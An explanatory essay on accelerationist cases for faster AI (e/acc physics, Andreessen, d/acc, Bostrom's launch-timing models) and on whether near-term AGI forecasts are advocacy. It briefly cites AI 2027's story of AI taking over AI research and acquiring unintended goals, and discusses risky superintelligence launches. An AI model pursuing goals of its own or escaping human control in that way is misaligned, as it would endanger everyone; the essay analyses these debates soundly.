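# Accelerationist arguments for rapid AI development, and the charge that forecasts of near-term AGI are advocacy

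## The two disputes and the texts they are about

In debates about artificial intelligence, accelerationism is the view that people should speed up AI progress, or at least not slow it down. Accelerationists are mostly concerned with progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some expect cures for diseases and economic growth to come sooner if AGI does. Others think that a rival will build AGI if they do not, or that governments do harm when they try to steer technology. Opponents reply that developers do not yet know how to control such systems, and that a slower pace would give them time to learn.

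A separate dispute is about people who predict AGI within a few years. Some critics say these forecasts work as promotion, meaning writing that brings money, status or influence to a company, product or cause, whether or not the author intends it. Other critics call them advocacy, meaning writing intended to bring about a decision or policy. The forecasters answer that they are trying to be accurate.

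Whether fast AI progress would be good depends on its benefits and risks and on people's values. Whether a forecast is honest is a separate question, which depends on how its author arrived at it. Answering these questions does not settle whether the forecast is correct, because both honest forecasters and salesmen can get the date right or wrong.

### The main texts

Eight texts come up repeatedly in both disputes.

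- July 2022: Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, derive a case for acceleration from thermodynamics.
- October 2023: The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, presents technology as the only lasting source of growth.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, a former OpenAI researcher's essay series, calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
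- April 2025: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a dated story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.
- October 2025: Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the full automation of work is inevitable and worth hastening.
- February 2026: The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the deaths that delay would allow against the risk of a disastrous launch.
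- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes a three-step plan for slowing down; he is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

The 2022 notes belong to a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, whose pseudonym is "Beff Jezos", announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Andreessen uses the older, broader word "accelerationism", which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Many people who want faster AI have no tie to e/acc and no interest in its physics.

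### What the words mean

Writers define AGI differently. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner, takes it to be AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. One proposal on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027. A reader there asked whether plumbing counts as knowledge work, since plumbers have to know a great deal but also have to climb under houses. Bostrom declines to define the term precisely, because his argument does not depend on the exact threshold. The definition matters a lot for forecasts, though, because two people with identical expectations about the technology can give years far apart if only one of them counts physical jobs.

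Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines it slightly more strictly in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Many people who expect superintelligence soon after AGI expect it to come through an intelligence explosion, an idea associated with the mathematician I. J. Good. AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up the research further. This process is also called recursive self-improvement, a term that Anthropic's research institute, quoted in Nicholas Felstead (2026), uses for an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". *AI 2027* quantifies the milder, early form of the loop as a multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress.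 A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it.

Whether such a loop keeps accelerating or dies out depends on whether AI's growing contribution to research outweighs the increasing difficulty of the remaining discoveries. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the current debate. The writer Ramez Naam expects diminishing returns to slow the loop, and notes that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process. Smith contrasts this view with a report by the evaluation group METR, which guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

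A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that readers can later check for accuracy. A timeline, in this field, is a person's whole spread of probability over the dates at which AGI or some other milestone might arrive. People usually quote a single year from it, and the choice of year can mislead. A hypothetical forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spread the other 47% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year by which the running total passes 50% and the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its site to prevent this confusion, explaining that 2027 had been the team's modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

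Much of the forecasting relies on a measure called the time horizon. An AI model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon on certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by nearly eleven.

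### Why a detailed story is less likely than its parts

A scenario is one detailed story of how the future could go. Detail gives readers something definite to picture and to argue with, and it also lowers the odds that the story comes true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is the product:

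0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Each step is likely, but the full story has about one chance in six. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If the second step follows almost automatically from the first, its conditional probability is close to 1, and adding it barely lowers the probability of the story. A long scenario whose events follow from one another can therefore be more probable than a short one built from unrelated surprises.

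A scenario can be unlikely even when its ending is likely, because other scenarios can end the same way. Suppose four mutually exclusive scenarios are each 17% likely, and all end with superintelligence by a given year. Together they make that ending 68% likely. So a critic who shows that one episode in a scenario is improbable has not shown much about the outcome. A reader who finds every episode believable should still be less confident in the scenario as a whole.

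Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when any one of them is unlikely. He recalled that his team had given a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems in their story end up with.

He also pointed out an opposing difficulty. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely option month by month will always leave it out. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so an uneventful story is slightly less likely than an eventful one. A realistic scenario probably has to include a few things that its authors consider unlikely, and Lifland concedes that critics can use these against it.

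### One forecast, several uses

People have recently used forecasts much like "AGI may arrive within three years" to raise money, to justify racing to build AGI, and to support calls to slow its development.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay series, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he concluded in part that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In July the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a way to slow down, citing the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. By September Amodei was writing that "we must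 slow the pace". He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he gave the faster progress since the summer as one of his two reasons for changing course.

An author who calls for restraint can also be suspected of self-interest. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that the company's peers abroad agreed and that someone could enforce it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) set that suggestion beside an old complaint that the company practises "doom marketing" by advertising its products as dangerously good. The same post can be both a sincere warning and good publicity, so the policy an author recommends is weak evidence of the author's motive.

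Writers on the "faster" side have commercial interests too. Andreessen invests in technology companies. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for AI systems meant to automate work, and their essay on inevitability ends with a notice that they are hiring software engineers.

### Near or far, faster or slower

Getting from "AGI is near" to "go faster" takes a further premise, for instance that the benefits outweigh the dangers, or that a hostile state will otherwise get there first. Getting from "AGI is near" to "go slower" takes a different one, such as that safety research has fallen behind. People who think AGI is a long way off can also come down on either side. If "soon" means within a few years, the positions form a grid:

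| | Faster | Slower, or more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dario Amodei (since September 2026) |
| AGI not soon | Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil | Dan Williams |

Aschenbrenner argues for speed largely because he wants the United States to reach AGI before China. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, falls into the same category as Amodei. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards.

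The Mechanize founders are the clearest proof that someone can want to hurry toward AGI without believing it is near. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says they started the company partly because they believe AGI is relatively far off, a belief he thinks is mistaken. A distant date even makes haste easier to defend, since it leaves more years to deal with whatever goes wrong.

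Williams fits his cell more loosely. He doubts that AI will improve itself, or transform the world, as fast as the most excited observers expect. But he grants that they may be right and says this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He is urging caution more than demanding a slowdown. The critic Molly White would probably object to the grid itself. In *Effective obfuscation* she complains that effective accelerationists and effective altruists (a movement that has put much of its effort into the risk of human extinction from AI) both assume that AGI is imminent. She writes that this assumption leaves little room to discuss present harms such as algorithmic bias and the erosion of artists' rights.

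Other people are harder to classify. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then, under many of the assumptions he tries, pausing briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist, and says the same of an essay Amodei had recently posted. Within months Amodei was asking for a slower pace, so labels for people in this debate can go out of date quickly.

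Some of the dispute does not depend on when AGI will arrive. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) covers one such exchange, in which the investor David Sacks likened Amodei's proposals to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei answered that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as a drag on technology, that people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple.

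*AI 2027* belongs in the top row but does not place itself in a column. It says that its scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. Critics who call it advocacy for a slowdown are in effect placing it in the right-hand column despite that disclaimer.

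## The case from progress, markets and physics

The founders of e/acc want faster AI whether or not AGI is near, because they think the laws of physics favour the spread of intelligence. Andreessen reaches much the same conclusion from economic history. He and the founders also argue that central control of technology fails, and Verdon adds that slowing AI would give too much power to whoever slowed it.

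### From Nick Land to e/acc

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that was escaping human control. He welcomed this, though he expected nothing recognisably human to survive it. In a 2013 manifesto, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version, which would take over the technology that capitalism had produced, especially automation, and use it to build a post-capitalist society.

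The newer movement borrows from Land but drops his pessimism. Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him, but says this machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is", which is nearly the opposite of Land's view. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), written by a veteran of the older scene, calls e/acc "a centrist accelerationism". It quotes Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, objecting that e/acc was nonpartisan and that technological optimism was at its core.

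Verdon came to the subject from physics. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's experimental lab, before founding the computing startup Extropic. He meant e/acc to counter "doomers", the movement's word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

### The argument from thermodynamics

The physical argument runs roughly as follows:

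1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself so as to capture and dissipate that energy.
2. Life and intelligence are especially good at this, so the universe favours their spread.
3. People should therefore help, by building more intelligence and using more energy.

The first step draws on dissipative adaptation, an idea the physicist Jeremy England developed at MIT in the 2010s. England studied matter that an outside source keeps driving, such as a cluster of molecules under a flickering light. To change shape, the cluster has to get over an energy barrier. A burst of absorbed energy can carry it over, and if the energy then escapes as heat, the cluster cannot easily change back. After many such steps, it can end up in a shape that looks well suited to absorbing energy from that light.

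The mathematics behind it compares a change with its own reversal. In its simplest form:

probability of the change ÷ probability of the exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the change produces (loosely, the disorder it adds to the system and its surroundings), and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS/k is 10, the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do useful work) and turns more of it into entropy. They apply this idea at increasingly large scales. In their account, evolution favours whatever replicates well, and intelligence helps an organism find patterns that lead it to resources. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and argue that capitalism moves resources toward the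 useful ones. They write that the purpose of e/acc is to follow the "will of the universe".

The argument first goes wrong at its second step, because the equation compares each change with its own reverse, not with other possible futures. A dry log would release a lot of energy if it burned, and ash never turns back into wood, yet the log can sit in a shed for decades if nothing sets it alight. In England's work, too, what happens depends on which states the matter can easily reach as well as how much energy it dissipates along the way. Heavy dissipation also isn't unique to intelligence, since a wildfire can release in an afternoon the energy a forest took decades to store.

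In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White thinks accelerationists' scientific language is meant to impress technologists, who trust things that sound scientific. She points to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines results physicists keep separate. The borrowed physics is real, but it doesn't support a prediction about civilisations.

Verdon has since shifted his position a little. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he put more weight on persistence, arguing that systems grow more intelligent because they have to predict their surroundings to survive. He said he was preparing papers with researchers from the school of Karl Friston, the neuroscientist known for the "free energy principle". Friston's free energy is a statistical measure of how badly a system's model predicts what it senses, and in his theory organisms keep it low. Supporters of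 e/acc want to capture thermodynamic free energy, and they hold that more of it is better. Verdon says the two are connected. The papers would have to show how, and that the connection holds for whole societies.

### Measuring progress in watts

Verdon measures civilisation's progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964 to classify civilisations by the power they use. Carl Sagan later turned it into a continuous formula:

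K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. A Type I civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts, and a Type II civilisation uses 10²⁶, roughly the output of a star. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10¹³, so

K ≈ (13.3 − 6) / 10 = 0.73

Each increase of 0.1 in K, a civilization's rating on the Kardashev scale, takes ten times as much power. Reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power as the world uses now, which would require a little over 300 years if consumption grew by 2% a year. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the energy consumption of rich countries and then multiply that level by 1,000. A thousandfold rise from today's world total would by itself bring K to 1.03.

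If nuclear plants on the ground supplied all of that, their heat would equal about a sixth of the energy Earth absorbs from the Sun, or roughly ten times the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Growth on this scale would probably have to happen largely in space, and Verdon wants to move much of the world's computing into a swarm of satellites around the Sun.

The formula captures very little of what is good. Verdon counts only energy that goes toward a civilisation's "sustenance and growth", but P has no such restriction, so a wasteful society scores as well as a careful one. A planet of contented people and a planet of machines that feel nothing get the same K if they draw the same power.

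### Whether a tendency is a reason

Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that anyone should help. David Hume argued that premises about what is the case do not, by themselves, yield a conclusion about what people ought to do. A reader commenting on Jezos and bayeslord's post made the same point with the example of a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines because the "will of the universe" is for the patient's nutrients to return to the soil.

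*What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that e/acc supporters answer Hume's objection by saying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That answer doesn't help much, because an inevitable outcome needs no support, and people who can prevent an outcome still need a reason to want it. Verdon told Manifold that nobody has the power to stop progress, but he also warned that doomers could bring about a totalitarian world government that stifles it. He seems to reconcile these claims by holding that the outcome is fixed but the amount of suffering before it is not. In that case the reason to act is to reduce suffering, and thermodynamics doesn't imply that suffering is good or bad.

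A better reply is the slogan "accelerate or die". Families, firms and cultures that stop adapting lose out to those that continue, so anyone who wants something of theirs to last needs to keep up. Most people do want that, so the argument gives them a reason to adapt as well as describing what happens. But Verdon himself describes a trade-off in which a lineage must change to stay fit, but if it changes quickly, it stops resembling what it started as. He says he is at peace with every branch, including machines with no remaining tie to humans. The argument gives someone who cares about people, and not about whatever replaces them, no reason to hurry toward that last branch.

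Verdon also proposes replacing ordinary ideas of good and bad with persistence. He says pain is a noisy signal that an organism may be about to die, so maximising survival directly makes more sense than chasing pleasure. But the reason a feeling evolved need not be the reason it matters. People evolved a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, but they don't value a birthday cake for its calories. His objection to the view that only pleasure counts is fairer, since that view seems to imply that people should seek out slot machines and drugs. Many moral philosophers also reject it, without replacing it with a quantity from physics.

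In a comment under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the forum LessWrong, one reader defends Verdon against the charge that he would accept an AI that killed everyone. The commenter says Verdon does not expect this to happen, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Jezos and bayeslord similarly claim that "zombie" intelligences, which have no inner life, would lose the evolutionary contest to conscious ones. This makes e/acc less alarming, but it also shows that its moral case depends on the value of consciousness. Thermodynamics then supports only the prediction that conscious minds will win, and the e/acc notes give no evidence for that prediction.

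### Variance, markets and growth

The more usable part of the doctrine is about variety. Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. If a population starts with equal numbers of two strains, one leaving one offspring per parent and the other three, the average is 2. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the second strain and the average is 2.5. If both strains had left two offspring per parent, the average would have stayed at 2. Jezos and bayeslord think an economy works the same way, and that regulators who cannot model a chaotic system end up suppressing the variety that lets it adapt.

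Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, suggested to Verdon that worried people would accept as much variety as possible if someone reduced the chance of it going very badly wrong for humans. Verdon answered that this trade is impossible because caution removes the extreme events that produce breakthroughs. That may be true of some regulation, but selection improves a population only because the failures leave the rest alive. If one strain can kill the other as it dies out, the arithmetic above no longer applies. Much of the disagreement between accelerationists and their opponents is about whether AI is a technology of that kind, which Fisher's theorem cannot settle.

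The LessWrong commenter similarly divides the two camps by whether they believe that markets alone will make AI behave well.

Andreessen names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth, because birth rates are falling and resources are limited. He calls the market economy "a discovery machine" and says it reveals which technologies are worth having. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that knowledge of what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that prices can gather it but no central planner can.

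Most economists would agree that living standards rise over the long run mainly because of technology. Andreessen's examples support that claim, but they are weaker evidence for his case about markets. He mentions the Green Revolution, which foundations and governments paid for, and the internet, which began as a US Defense Department project.

Andreessen's most specific evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The rest goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". The estimate is an average over American innovations in the second half of the twentieth century, and it covers only how the gains are divided, not what a technology might do to bystanders. It also suggests a problem for his view, because if a company's profits reflect so little of the good it does, there is no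 particular reason to expect them to reflect the harm.

He is more conventional about jobs than some other accelerationists. He argues that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The principle does imply that people would always have something to trade, but they might not be able to live on the pay if a machine will do the same work for pennies. The founders of Mechanize, by contrast, expect AI to automate all work and want that to happen sooner.

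Andreessen's boldest claim in the manifesto is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He doesn't estimate how many people a given delay would kill, or subtract any deaths that faster AI might cause, which is the comparison Bostrom later attempts. The manifesto has no citations, only a list of "patron saints" to read, including Land, the two people who wrote the e/acc notes, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

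His argument about nuclear power is stronger. He says excessive caution kept countries from building plants that would have supplied clean energy, and that people are still suffering as a result. His history is questionable, since the precautionary principle he blames grew largely out of West German rules on air pollution. But the general point holds, and anyone who proposes to slow AI should count what people would lose from the delay.

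### Who holds the power

Verdon said on Manifold that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities", because a company or country whose AI was far ahead could predict everyone else's behaviour and so control them. Hsu argued that attempts at safety might produce such a gap, since dangerous AI has to be stopped everywhere or a single holdout would pull ahead. That would take something like a world government with authority over every lab, and whoever ran it could dominate the rest of humanity. Verdon added that such an office would attract the people least fit to hold it, and that a system with one central node fails completely once someone corrupts that node.

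His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, mainly through open source, meaning that developers publish their models for anyone to run and modify. He also encourages people to join smaller, rival labs.

Open release weakens a monopoly, since no single company can cut off access or quietly change what the model does. But it equalises less than Verdon suggests. He says himself that the rate of discovery depends on how many intelligent systems are running in parallel, and a government with a million chips can run far more copies of a public model than a student with one. People who want to do harm can also download the model, and nobody can recall it once they have. Verdon concedes that open source is "not perfect". He expects evenly matched AIs to have no incentive for a large war, but the powers of Europe were roughly matched in 1914 and still went to war.

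Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the worry about power but draws a different conclusion. He answered Andreessen within weeks in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and proposed an alternative called d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Unchained reports that he faulted both sides of the AI debate for plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

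Buterin would speed up technology selectively. He favours inventions that help people protect themselves rather than do damage, and that spread power rather than concentrate it. Vaccines and clean indoor air are good examples because they make a pandemic less dangerous, whether it comes from nature or a laboratory, without requiring anyone to surrender authority. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) reports progress on open-source vaccines, prediction markets and cryptographic proofs that let people confirm facts about their identity without revealing the rest.

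It is difficult to tell whether a technology favours attack or defence. A program that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and thieves who want to exploit them. Defence also tends to improve after an attack has shown where it is needed, just as cities cleaned up smog after living with it for years. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI were also the last, there would be no chance to improve defences afterwards.

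Buterin takes that possibility seriously enough to go beyond d/acc's usual methods. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) summarises two proposals from the follow-up: legal liability for the people who develop, deploy and use AI, and a "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial computing hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99%. The pause is a fallback in case liability proves too weak. An international body would have to operate the switch, so Hsu's argument about central authority applies, although temporarily restricting large data centres would give that body much less power than running the labs would.

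Buterin and Verdon debated these positions in March 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's venture capital firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) sums up the core question as whether anyone can steer acceleration. Verdon's tone has softened since 2022. He told Manifold that he had wanted to give Silicon Valley an opposing view when every AI lab seemed to him a "doomer lab". He said the time had come for a synthesis, so he was at a conference in Berkeley to argue with the doomers in person. He praised the Trump administration's AI policy for leaning toward deregulation, and Elon Musk for planning to put AI computing in orbit.

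Hsu asked Verdon what he would tell a talented young man frightened by the doomers. Verdon advised finding the work that would do most to move civilisation up the Kardashev scale, perhaps at a rocket company, in biotechnology, or at one of the AI labs that are "less doomer-y".

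## The case from lives lost to delay

Andreessen says that lives are lost when AI is slowed, but he never estimates how many. Bostrom has tried to count them twice and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2003 he mainly counted people who might live in the distant future, but in 2026 he counted only people alive now.

### Why future people favour caution

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom notes that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses. That energy could sustain a civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He supposes that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run human minds, he estimates the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

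This sounds like an argument for enormous haste, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay loses only the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even if the usable future were only one billion years long, a one-point risk of extinction would cost on average

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who cares equally about all possible people should put safety first, because humans can realistically cause delays of only years or decades.

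The answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever anyone decides. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the galaxies left empty afterwards are no further loss. Delay also matters more, because a woman who dies of cancer a year before the cure arrives has missed it for good, and it doesn't help her that someone born later will benefit. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people with this view would have to weigh speed against safety. He does that weighing in his 2026 paper, so the paper is less of a reversal than it might seem.

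### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient with a failing heart may do better to accept a large chance of dying in surgery than to go untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could help scientists cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His first model has two options, launching immediately and never launching. Let L₀ be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, L₁ the number if the launch succeeds, and p the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

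(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, which means p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). For L₁ he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People with that risk would live for 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. The threshold is then

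p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would still raise life expectancy. This result depends almost entirely on how much medicine is assumed to extend life. If success added only 20 years to each life, L₁ would be 60 and the threshold would drop to 33%.

Bostrom said on LessWrong that he had picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to rebut the claim that even modest AI risk must lower life expectancy. He also denied that the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable, since it leaves out much else that people care about.

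### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. People will die of ordinary causes in the meantime, so the case for waiting depends on how much safer each year of delay makes the system.

A simplified example shows the trade. Suppose that a share m of the population dies each year, that a successful launch would give everyone else a very long life, and that the risk of catastrophe is currently p. If everyone waits a year, a share m of them lose the 1 − p chance they had of a long life. In exchange, the risk falls by some amount, written −p′. Waiting pays as long as

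−p′ > m × (1 − p), or equivalently −p′/(1 − p) > m

If the annual death rate m is 0.7%, close to the world's actual rate, and the risk p is 20%, then m × (1 − p) = 0.007 × 0.8 = 0.0056. Waiting is therefore justified only if the risk falls by at least 0.56 percentage points a year. People should wait if a year of research would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but launch if it would cut it only to 19.7%.

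Bostrom's own version also gives credit for the years that people live while they wait. His condition works out as

−p′ > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). He assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years.

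Very slow and very fast research both favour an early launch, while research at a moderate pace favours the longest wait. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of the remaining risk a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that people should launch at once. If research removes 90% a year, most of the risk is gone within two years.

Bostrom simplifies by giving everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that rate produces an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people die old, so a one-year delay would lead to less than a third as many deaths as his model implies. With 0.75% in his formula, the best wait in the 20% case grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right wait is somewhat shorter, since today's population will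 die at a higher rate as it ages. His advice to launch immediately still holds when the risk is low, for example when it starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year.

### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, for people who care less about the distant future. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now, so there is less to gain by hurrying toward a very long life. He next allows for the possibility that life after a successful launch might be twice as good, which favours hurrying.

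The third is that people may value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although their average remaining years would be the same if they declined. He uses a mild version of this aversion, taken from health economics, which on its own would make a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much.

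The table shows his best waiting times if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| What the model includes | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
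| Extra years worth less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These answers are fairly stable, but others change a lot as Bostrom adds the same three assumptions. With a 50% risk and research that removes only 1% of it a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. He advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

He also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as policymakers sometimes do. He thinks this favours an earlier launch, because poor and sick people have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Most 80-year-olds, unlike ten-year-olds, also can't wait twenty years for a safer launch.

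A different idea of fairness, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, favours the young. It holds that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, and that further years add little. On this view, a failed launch would mainly harm the young. Bostrom replies that a long old age looks unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

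### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a further assumption, that safety research will speed up once researchers have a real AGI to study. They could test the system itself and use it to help with the work. In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The share of the risk that remains after those 1.3 years is

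0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52

Five years of research before the system exists, cutting the risk by 10% a year, would leave about 59% of the original risk (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). So about 16 months of work on the real system would reduce the risk more than those five years of earlier research.

With those rates, it makes sense to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is five years away and the current risk is 20%. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause after AGI arrives is under four months. If developers could have AGI immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

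He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A very dangerous system will fail repeatedly, but a pass does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. No single launch date suits every system, so the best plan is a rule for responding to the test results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

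These conclusions depend on rates that Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. The plan also requires developers to stop just when they would lose the most by stopping. One LessWrong commenter compared it to accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the edge.

Bostrom has doubts about pauses and lists fourteen ways one could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may leap forward dangerously when the pause ends. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban, because people may prefer to wait a little longer each time a launch date arrives.

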